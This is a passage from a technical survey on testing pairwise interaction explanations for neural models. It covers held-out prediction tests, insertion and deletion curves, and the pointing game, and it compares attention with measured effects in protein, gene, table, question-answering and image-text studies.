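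$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\hat v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\hat v(S)$ is the output predicted by adding up the scores of the inputs and pairs in $S$, and $\bar v$ is the average output. A value of 0 means the scores predict the output no better than always predicting the average.

As an example, suppose the invented sentiment model from the first section also adds 2 whenever "funny" is present. An analyst runs it with no words (output 0), "good" (3), "not" (−1), "funny" (2) and "not good" (−2), then fits two formulas by least squares. The one with single scores only is 1 + 1 for "good" − 3 for "not" + 1 for "funny". The one with a score for the pair "not" and "good" recovers the model exactly: 3 for "good", −1 for "not", 2 for "funny" and −4 for the pair. Three subsets remain for the test:

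| Words in place | Model's output | Single scores only | With the pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "funny", "good" | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| "funny", "not" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average output is 2, so the total squared deviation is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The single scores have a total squared error of 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, so their $R^2$ is 1 − 8/14, or about 0.43. Adding the pair score raises $R^2$ to 1. Both formulas give the correct output for the complete text, so checking only the original prediction would have shown no difference.

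Adding pair scores can never worsen the least-squares fit on the runs used to compute them, so the test needs subsets that were not in those runs. Mixed differences in new contexts are a stricter test because the single effects, which can inflate $R^2$, cancel out. When "funny" is present, the mixed difference of "not" and "good" is 0 − 5 − 1 + 2 = −4. The second formula predicts −4, while the first predicts zero for every pair.

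Test results also depend on which subsets are used. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, kept each image patch and word with probability $p$, and varied $p$ between tests. They compared rankings of outputs instead of using $R^2$, because many attribution methods don't produce scores on the output's scale. Their own method fits its scores to random masks with a chosen $p$. Fitting with a higher $p$ gave better predictions for lightly masked inputs, and fitting with a lower $p$ gave better predictions for heavily masked ones. A method can therefore look good because the test uses the kind of masks it was fitted to.

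### Insertion and deletion with pairs

Insertion and deletion curves show how the output changes as the analyst adds or removes inputs in order of importance. Pair scores don't give such an order. Suppose one word raises the output by 2, and two other words raise it by 5 but only together. The best pair to insert then leaves out the best single word.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues therefore search separately at each size $k$ for the set with the highest predicted output and the set with the lowest. They run the model on both and add up the differences:

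$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(S_k^{\max})-v(S_k^{\min})\bigr]$$

In the "funny, not good" example, the formula with the pair score selects "good" as the best single word and "not" as the worst, a difference of 3 − (−1) = 4. It selects "good" and "funny" as the best two words and "not" and "good" as the worst two, a difference of 5 − (−2) = 7. With all three words, the best and worst sets are the same, so the difference is 0 and the total is 11. The Shapley values are +1 for "good", −3 for "not" and +2 for "funny". Ranking the words by these values makes "funny" the best single word, which lowers the first difference to 3 and the total to 10.

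Long inputs have too many sets to check them all, so Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues use a greedy search. A poor result may therefore come from the search and not the scores. The test needs scores for single features as well as pairs. This put the method of Moeller and colleagues, described in the section on second derivatives, at a disadvantage, because it scores only pairs of a word and an image patch.

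### Comparing scores with human knowledge

Pair scores can also be compared with human annotations, but agreement with annotations is different from faithfulness. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) measures the two separately, along with complexity and simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation. It evaluates explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases.

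If a pair score differs from an annotation, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may rely on different pairs than people do. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues found a case where the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" in a caption to an image patch with the word "dollar". An annotator would mark this as an error, but the model may have matched the spellings. An analyst can test this by covering the patch and checking whether the effect of "doll" on the similarity score changes. Agreement is also ambiguous, because a poor method can highlight sensible pairs that the model doesn't use.

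The annotations also have to be about pairs. To compare SPEX's results with the sentences labelled in HotpotQA, the question-answering dataset, Kang and colleagues took the $r$ strongest interactions and calculated the average share of labelled sentences in them:

$$\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{|S^*\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

Here $S^*$ is the set of labelled sentences and $S_i$ is the $i$-th strongest interaction. Two labelled sentences count as a perfect match regardless of the sign of their interaction, whether they complement each other or repeat the same fact.

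Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, criticise SPEX on similar grounds. They object that the annotations were "a flat set of words", which doesn't match the interactions SPEX produces. (The labels are actually for sentences, but the objection still holds.) Their paper proposes five tiers of evidence for explanation methods and grades several methods, including SPEX and iterative random forests, which find interactions from inputs that repeatedly occur together in decision trees:

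| Tier | Evidence required | Iterative random forests | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts well; the explanation reflects it and is useful | Robust | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts can check the results | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Results are stable and mean the same to different readers | Robust | Unaddressed |
| 4 | The method works on many datasets, including some with known answers | Partial | Partial |
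| 5 | New experiments confirm its findings | Robust | Unaddressed |

Yu co-authored both methods, so the criticism of SPEX doesn't come from a rival. But the tiers were inspired by work on iterative random forests, so that method's high grades are less informative. SPEX's last grade seems harsh, because replacing four words in the trolley problem was a small experiment of the kind required for the fifth tier.

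The second tier includes useful advice on expert review, such as adding controls and hiding which results the method scores highly. In a study of a heart disease, biologists judged a mix of high-ranked, middle-ranked and random gene interactions without knowing which ones the random forests had ranked highly. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of five suggested genes and gene interactions. This is strong evidence that the method can lead to discoveries, but it tests the model and the explanation together. If an experiment fails, the explanation may still accurately describe what the model learned, and the model may have learned something false.

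Some datasets mark links between parts of a text. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) collected such links from several annotators for two tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and checking claims against evidence. These links match pair scores better than flat sets of marked words do, although they record people's reasoning rather than the model's.

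### The four-image pointing game

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues build inputs for which the expected answer is obvious, so they don't have to annotate each case. They combine four labelled images into one grid and write a text that names up to four of the objects. One grid in their 2026 study shows a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop. In a model that rates how well the text fits the image, the word "koala" should have positive interactions with the patches showing the koala and negative ones with the other three images.

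The result is the share of the total absolute score that follows this pattern. If the scores for the word "koala" add up to +6 with the koala, +2 with the fish, −2 with the laptop and 0 with the balloon, the result is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8. When the text names several objects, a single importance score per patch can't show which word each patch belongs to.

The paper gives 0.25 as the result of a random explanation, which is right for positive scores spread evenly over the four images. But by the printed formula, scores with random signs would get 0.5 on average, because half of the scores inside the right image would be positive and half of those outside it would be negative. Signed scores therefore need a higher random baseline than 0.25.

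Checking pair scores against an expected answer assumes that the model works as expected. With the same explanation method, the newer model SigLIP-2 usually did better than CLIP, and the paper concludes that SigLIP-2 can be explained more faithfully. But SigLIP-2 may instead be better at linking words to the right objects, which would raise its results even if the explanations of both models were equally faithful.

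### Stability and randomised models

As the section on baselines showed, a correct pair score can change with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about integrated gradients, which splits the output of $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) equally between the two features when the baseline is (0, 0) but credits only $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0). If a pair appears with only one of two reasonable baselines, the result depends on that baseline and should be reported with it.

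When no baseline is clearly right, averaging over many can help. In one simulation with products, Janizek and colleagues found that this identified the planted interactions better than either single baseline they tried. Baselines drawn from the training data worked best.

Repeating the calculation with a new random sample tests for estimation error. If the top pairs change, the estimate needs more model runs. But stability is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because a method that simply scored neighbouring words higher would also give the same result every time. Its scores would look plausible too, since interactions tend to weaken with distance.

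Randomising the model can expose a method whose scores don't depend on what the network has learned. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on ten products of features, each of a different size, then compared its pair scores with those of a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. Both rank correlations were 0, so the scores depended on what the network had learned. A method based only on word distance would have had a correlation of 1. Passing this test is necessary but doesn't prove that the scores are right, because wrong scores can also change with the weights.

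### A sequence of tests

The following order starts with cheap tests that can rule out a result early:

1. **Run the code on a function with known scores.** For the three-input game from the section on averaging, the Shapley interaction scores should be 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. This catches wrong signs and factors of two, which occur even in published formulas.
2. **Predict unseen outputs.** Fit one formula with single scores and one with pairs to the same model runs, then compare them on new masks. Include lightly masked texts if the explanation is meant for small edits. If the pairs don't improve the predictions, there is little reason to interpret them.
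3. **Measure some pairs directly.** Sample the mixed differences of the strongest pairs, as described for long inputs, along with those of some random pairs. The strong pairs should have the predicted signs and larger values than the random ones.
4. **Change the sample and the baseline, one at a time.** Report which pairs keep their sign and approximate rank.
5. **Randomise the weights.** If the ranking of pairs stays much the same, it mostly reflects the input or the method.
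6. **Plant an interaction, if retraining is possible.** For example, train a copy of the model on texts where two rare words change the label only when both are present. First confirm from the outputs that the copy has learned the rule, then check whether the method finds the pair.
7. **Ask people last.** Mix the strongest pairs with random ones and hide which are which. Where the reviewers disagree with the scores, edit the words in question and see what the model does.

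## What experiments show about attention and other pair scores

Three papers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They studied mostly recurrent networks that use attention to average word vectors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.47 with gradient-based importance, depending on the dataset, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, and found that ordering them by gradients often required fewer removals. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, independently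 of the part of the network that computes them. They instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different weights. These weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and on three of four datasets a simpler network performed much worse when it had to use them than when it used the originals. The dispute was about the importance of single words, so it left open whether attention identifies interacting pairs.

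Newer results on single inputs also give reason for caution about attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the prompt received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it complied. The words "do not" received 0.006 in both cases. In *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), which relates pedestrian flow to the surrounding buildings, the zone with the most attention did not contribute meaningfully to the prediction, according to Shapley values.

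### Protein contacts

Researchers can determine experimentally which residues touch in a folded protein, so pair scores can be checked against known contacts. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, used contacts to compare attention with the categorical Jacobian, which measures how replacing one residue changes a model's predictions at the other positions.

The attention score takes one model run per protein, while the Jacobian takes 19 per residue. Thorstenson ranked all 660 heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model by how well each head's weights identified the known contacts in ten proteins, then averaged the ten best heads. On the same chip, the median time per protein was 0.05 seconds for attention and 30 seconds for the Jacobian.

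To test on proteins the model had probably not seen in training, Thorstenson started with 553 proteins deposited since September 2022 and removed those with close relatives in a large sequence database. That left 56, of which 39 were long enough. Thorstenson used ten to choose the heads and the other 29 to test them. For a protein with 200 residues, the result is the share of the 100 highest-scoring pairs that are real contacts, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart.

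| Score from ESM-2 | Contact labels | Real contacts among the top pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | none | 0.163 |
| Average of the heads in the last 30% of layers | none | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | none | 0.369 |
| Best single head | yes | 0.396 |
| Regression fitted to all heads | yes | 0.457 |
| Average of the ten best heads | yes | 0.459 |

The ten selected heads beat the categorical Jacobian by 9 percentage points, but every attention score that beats it uses labels. The plain average over all heads, which uses no labels, finds fewer than half as many contacts as the Jacobian. Labels might have improved the Jacobian too, for example by showing which amino-acid replacements are most informative, but this comparison used none for it.

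Ten proteins also provide more data than it may seem, because a protein with 200 residues has 15,576 pairs at least 24 positions apart, each labelled as contact or no contact. Even so, finding the heads takes very little data. On an older benchmark, heads chosen from three proteins worked as well as those chosen from 50. The choice of heads matters more than how they are combined, since the regression, fitted to 50 labelled proteins, did no better than the simple average.

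Three other models gave gains of 5.9 to 9.4 points, but all were tested on the same 29 proteins, so these are not independent confirmations. The exception was the smallest version of ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, whose ten best heads scored 0.211 on 200 proteins from the older benchmark, below the Jacobian's 0.234. One head carries most of the contact information in this model, and averaging it with nine others weakens the signal. Using three heads raised the score to 0.275, but Thorstenson chose three after trying several numbers of heads on the same 200 proteins.

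Both methods did far better on the older benchmark, which comes from the study that introduced the categorical Jacobian. With the 650-million-parameter model, the attention score reached 0.762 and the Jacobian 0.733, which are 30 and 36 points higher than on the new proteins. Thorstenson treats the difference as an upper limit on how much the earlier scores were raised by proteins resembling the training data, because the new proteins may also be harder. The two sets also define a contact differently. Both use a distance limit of 8 ångströms, but they measure it between different atoms.

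Neither method worked on two versions of ProGen2, a protein model that generates sequences from left to right. On proteins from the older benchmark, the ten selected heads scored 0.112 in the larger version and 0.023 in the smaller one, while the Jacobian scored 0.056 and 0.013. Thorstenson used a variant of the Jacobian here that measures changes in the model's internal vectors instead of its logits. The two variants agree closely in ESM-2, but Thorstenson didn't test the logit version on ProGen2. Thorstenson suggests that contact information in attention may depend on training with context from both sides. The evidence for this is thin, because ProGen2 also differs from the other models in its design and training data.

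The attention score and the Jacobian shared roughly three quarters of their top pairs, and adding the two scores did not beat attention alone. For finding contacts, the Jacobian therefore seems to add nothing to the selected heads. It is still the better choice for studying how a mutation at one position changes the model's prediction at another, because it measures that effect. The attention score is at best a substitute, and Thorstenson's main test does not show how good a substitute it is.

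### Effects of suppressing a gene

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of single cells, with genes in place of words. Researchers have used the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this inference against experiments that suppress one gene at a time and record which other genes' activity changes.

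The main test used Geneformer and 280 suppressed genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. It paired each suppressed gene with 1,999 others, and the other gene changed in 2.8% of the pairs. The figures below give the probability that a score ranks a changed gene above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. The second column gives results for the same test in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina.

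| Predictor | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between their activities | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three properties of the second gene combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these properties | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The gene properties are the average activity, its variance and the share of cells in which the gene is not detected. None of them depends on which gene the experiment suppressed. They predict which genes change because some genes change easily whatever the experiment does. Attention alone scores 0.70 or 0.75, but most of that comes from the same tendency. When Kendiukhov compared each changed gene only with unchanged genes of similar properties, attention's score fell to 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells.

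A score can rank pairs well without containing any information specific to each pair, because some inputs tend to interact with every other input. Comparing the score with the best predictor built from single inputs shows whether this is happening.

Attention partly reflected known biology. In the first layer, it separated pairs of proteins known to interact from other pairs with a score of 0.64. In a late layer, it matched known regulatory relations with a score of 0.75. It is less clear how much of the regulatory signal goes beyond general gene activity. In one analysis, 76% of the signal disappeared after a correction for gene activity, but elsewhere the paper reports that 97% remained.

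Kendiukhov also switched off heads in Geneformer. Removing the 50 heads that best matched known regulatory relations barely changed the result (0.701 instead of 0.704), while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This seems to show that the supposedly regulatory heads don't matter, though some of the results were inevitable if they all came from layer 13, as the 0.704 figure did. Removing heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward steps of layers 13 to 15, left the result at exactly 0.704, and neither can affect attention weights that the model has already computed in layer 13.

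The study has no positive control, so it doesn't show that its test can detect a pair score known to capture causal relations between genes. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the negative result could in principle come from the test rather than the model. The study also compares attention only with statistics of the data. A score based on removing two genes from the model's input might have done better or just as badly.

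### Dependencies between table columns

Some models for tabular data learn a graph whose edges are supposed to show which columns interact. A transformer's attention map can serve as such a graph if each column is one token. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, tested three graph models and one transformer, FT-Transformer, on artificial tables with ten columns and a known graph. An edge joined two columns if they remained dependent when all other columns were known.

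Each model learned to predict one column from the other nine. The researchers compared the strength of each model's learned edges with the true graph. All four models scored about 0.5, which is chance, and training on up to 100,000 rows did not help. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find such graphs, scored close to 1 on normally distributed data and reasonably well on data with nonlinear relations.

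The learned graphs and attention maps therefore can't be used to identify the dependencies in these tables. The test can't show whether they reflect joint effects on the prediction. Suppose column A depends on B, B depends on C, and the model has to predict C. Once B is known, A adds no information about C, so a good model uses only B and doesn't need to learn the edge between A and B, even though that edge is real.

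In the normally distributed tables, the best prediction of any column is a weighted sum of its neighbours in the graph, which contains no interactions. If a model learned this sum perfectly, the mixed difference of every pair of inputs would be zero, and ranking the pairs by it would also score 0.5. A correct measure of joint effects would therefore do as badly on this test as attention. Edges to the predicted column are a fairer target, since the model needs that column's neighbours, but they are only 9 of the 45 possible edges.

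Dubbeldam and colleagues averaged the transformer's attention maps over all heads and layers. They argue that combining the maps differently would be unlikely to change their conclusion. The protein results give some reason to doubt this, because the average over all heads also did poorly there, but a few individual heads were highly informative.

Restricting the models to the true edges improved predictions for all models except one, mainly when training data was scarce. This improvement doesn't show which joint effects the unrestricted models had learned.

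### Predicting answers to edited questions

In a 2021 study of question answering, Ye and colleagues judged scores by a model's behaviour, whereas the three comparisons so far used facts about proteins, cells or data. They explained a RoBERTa model's answer to a question, then used only that explanation to predict whether the answer would change when they edited the text.

There were three tasks. In the first, which included the earlier question about two documentaries, the model had to say whether two things share a property, and the edits changed the property in one or both descriptions. The second used questions with two steps, such as what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be in 1992. The edits added a sentence that fits only the main part of the question, for example that Robert Lewandowski was voted the world's best striker that year. The third task used misleading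 sentences from an existing dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Basis for the prediction | Shared properties (50 questions) | Two steps (50 questions) | Misleading sentences (276 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52 | 56 | 52 |
| The model's confidence | 64 | 66 | 58 |
| Best of four single-token methods | 72 | 76 | 68 |
| Archipelago | 56 | 62 | 59 |
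| Attention attribution | 66 | 72 | 69 |
| Attention attribution, one layer at a time | 84 | 78 | 70 |

Layer-by-layer attention attribution, which Ye and colleagues introduced in this study, did best on all three tasks, but its lead is large only on the first. On two-step questions, the difference between 78% and 76% is one question.

For each method, the researchers chose the threshold between "will change" and "won't change" that gave the highest accuracy on the same questions used to test it. With only 50 questions, this inflates every method's accuracy. A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold still supports the result for shared properties. The new method scores 0.88 on this measure and the best single-token method scores 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

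Archipelago was barely better than always predicting the more common outcome. This may be because it masks nearly the whole input, which Ye and colleagues note can leave a nonsensical question and text. In addition, the score they describe is Archipelago's attribution score, which measures contribution rather than interaction.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pair scores suit question answering better than single-token scores, but they didn't test individual pairs. To predict whether changing "documentary" would matter, they added up all pair scores that involved either occurrence of the word in the film descriptions. That sum is a score for the words, and it would be the same if the method had paired them with the wrong tokens. The advantage of pair scores may therefore come from how attention attribution measures importance and not from information about pairs.

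The outcome Ye and colleagues predicted isn't a joint effect either. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever the first film is a documentary and ignores the second. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the mixed difference across the four versions of the text is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Yet the model's answer changes when the first film becomes a romance, so Ye and colleagues would classify it as comparing the films. For a model that says "yes" only if both are documentaries, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The researchers already had the model's answers to all four versions, so they could have computed the mixed difference for every question without running the model again.

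### Matching words to images

In the four-image pointing game, a pair score should link each object named in a text to the image that shows it. Baniecki and colleagues used the game in 2026 to compare attention relevance with meta-attributions. Attention relevance combines attention weights with gradients and gives each image patch one score. The meta-attributions measure how that score changes when words are removed from the text. The results below are for CLIP:

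| Objects named in the text | Attention relevance | Highest possible result with one score per patch | Meta-attributions based on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

With four objects, attention relevance can only score the same as a random explanation, because its patch scores are the same for every word. If 40% of the total lies on the koala and 20% on each of the other three images, "koala" gets 0.4 and the other words get 0.2 each, for an average of 0.25. Any other distribution over the four images has the same average. The average can't exceed 0.50 with two named objects or 0.33 with three, and attention relevance comes within a few hundredths of these limits, so it finds the named objects well but can't show which word belongs to which object.

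The column of limits follows from the rules of the game if all scores are positive, and isn't from the paper. Another first-order method, Grad-ECLIP, shows the same decline, from 0.71 to 0.25. The failure thus comes from using one score per patch and has little to do with attention. The comparison with a single named object is the fairest. There, the meta-attributions raised the result from 0.77 to 0.84 in CLIP, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 in the larger model MetaCLIP-2.

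With several objects, the meta-attributions do supply the missing links. Their result of 0.90 is well above the roughly 0.5 that random signed scores would get under the published formula, and it also beats two methods made for pairs. With four objects in CLIP, the weighted Banzhaf method that Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues published in 2025 reached 0.79, and the method of Moeller and colleagues, based on integrated Jacobians, reached 0.86. Both take much longer to compute than the meta-attributions. In MetaCLIP-2, the method of Moeller and colleagues matched the attention-based meta-attributions at 0.86.

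The ranking shows which method best recovers the links that people expect, but CLIP may rely on other links. The Banzhaf method fits its scores to the model's outputs on masked inputs, so it might do better in a test of how well the scores predict those outputs. Baniecki and colleagues did not run that test on the meta-attributions.

### Why the results differ

The five comparisons used different standards of truth and different ways of selecting attention heads:

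| Comparison | What counted as true | How the attention was selected | Result for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Physical contact | Best heads on labelled proteins | Better than the categorical Jacobian |
| Proteins | Physical contact | All heads | Much worse than the categorical Jacobian |
| Genes | Change after a gene is suppressed | One layer, chosen on other data | Adds nothing to single-gene properties |
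| Tables | Dependence between columns | All heads and layers | Chance |
| Questions | Change in the model's answer | Gradients of the output | Best method tested |
| Images | Expected match of word and object | Gradients of the output | Good for pairs only after words are removed |

Plain averages over all heads did badly in both cases where researchers tried them, and they can hide a few specialised heads. Researchers can use labels to identify the useful heads. Gradients have a similar effect without labels, because they give little weight to links that don't affect the output.

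Kendiukhov also used the data to choose Geneformer's best layer, then tested that choice on suppressed genes that had not been used to make it. This raised the result in K562 cells from 0.704 to 0.743, still far below the 0.881 for a gene's variance alone. Attention may be more informative in protein models because of what they learn from. The residues that touch a hidden residue help predict it, so training rewards attention between contacts. A model trained on undisturbed cells can perform well by learning which genes tend to be active together, but this doesn't necessarily show what happens when an experiment suppresses one of them. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

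Agreement with a known structure is also weak evidence of joint effects on the output. If a head always links residues that touch, but later layers do not use its output, it would get a perfect score for contacts even though switching it off would not change the model's output. Conversely, as in the earlier three-token examples, two inputs can interact without attending to each other.

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* is one of the few studies that compare attention with measured joint effects. It ranked the features of each input type, such as text or images, by a combination of gradients and attention rollout. It then formed pairs across input types from the top 10% of features, the next 10% and the 10% after that. On three datasets, pairs of higher-ranked features had stronger Shapley interactions. But the ranking scores single features, and features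 that matter a lot individually may have larger effects of every kind. The result suggests that attention can help narrow down the candidates, at the risk of missing features that matter only in combination. It doesn't show that attention between two features predicts their interaction.

A direct test would apply Thorstenson's procedure but use mixed differences, measured in the full context, as the labels for choosing heads. Measuring all of them takes 1,276 model runs for a 50-word text, or 12,760 for ten such texts. Measured values for other texts would then show whether the chosen heads predict joint effects there. If they did, ranking the pairs of a new text would take one run instead of 1,276. The test should also compare the heads with word distance and with the importance of the single words, since either could produce a good ranking without any information about the pair.
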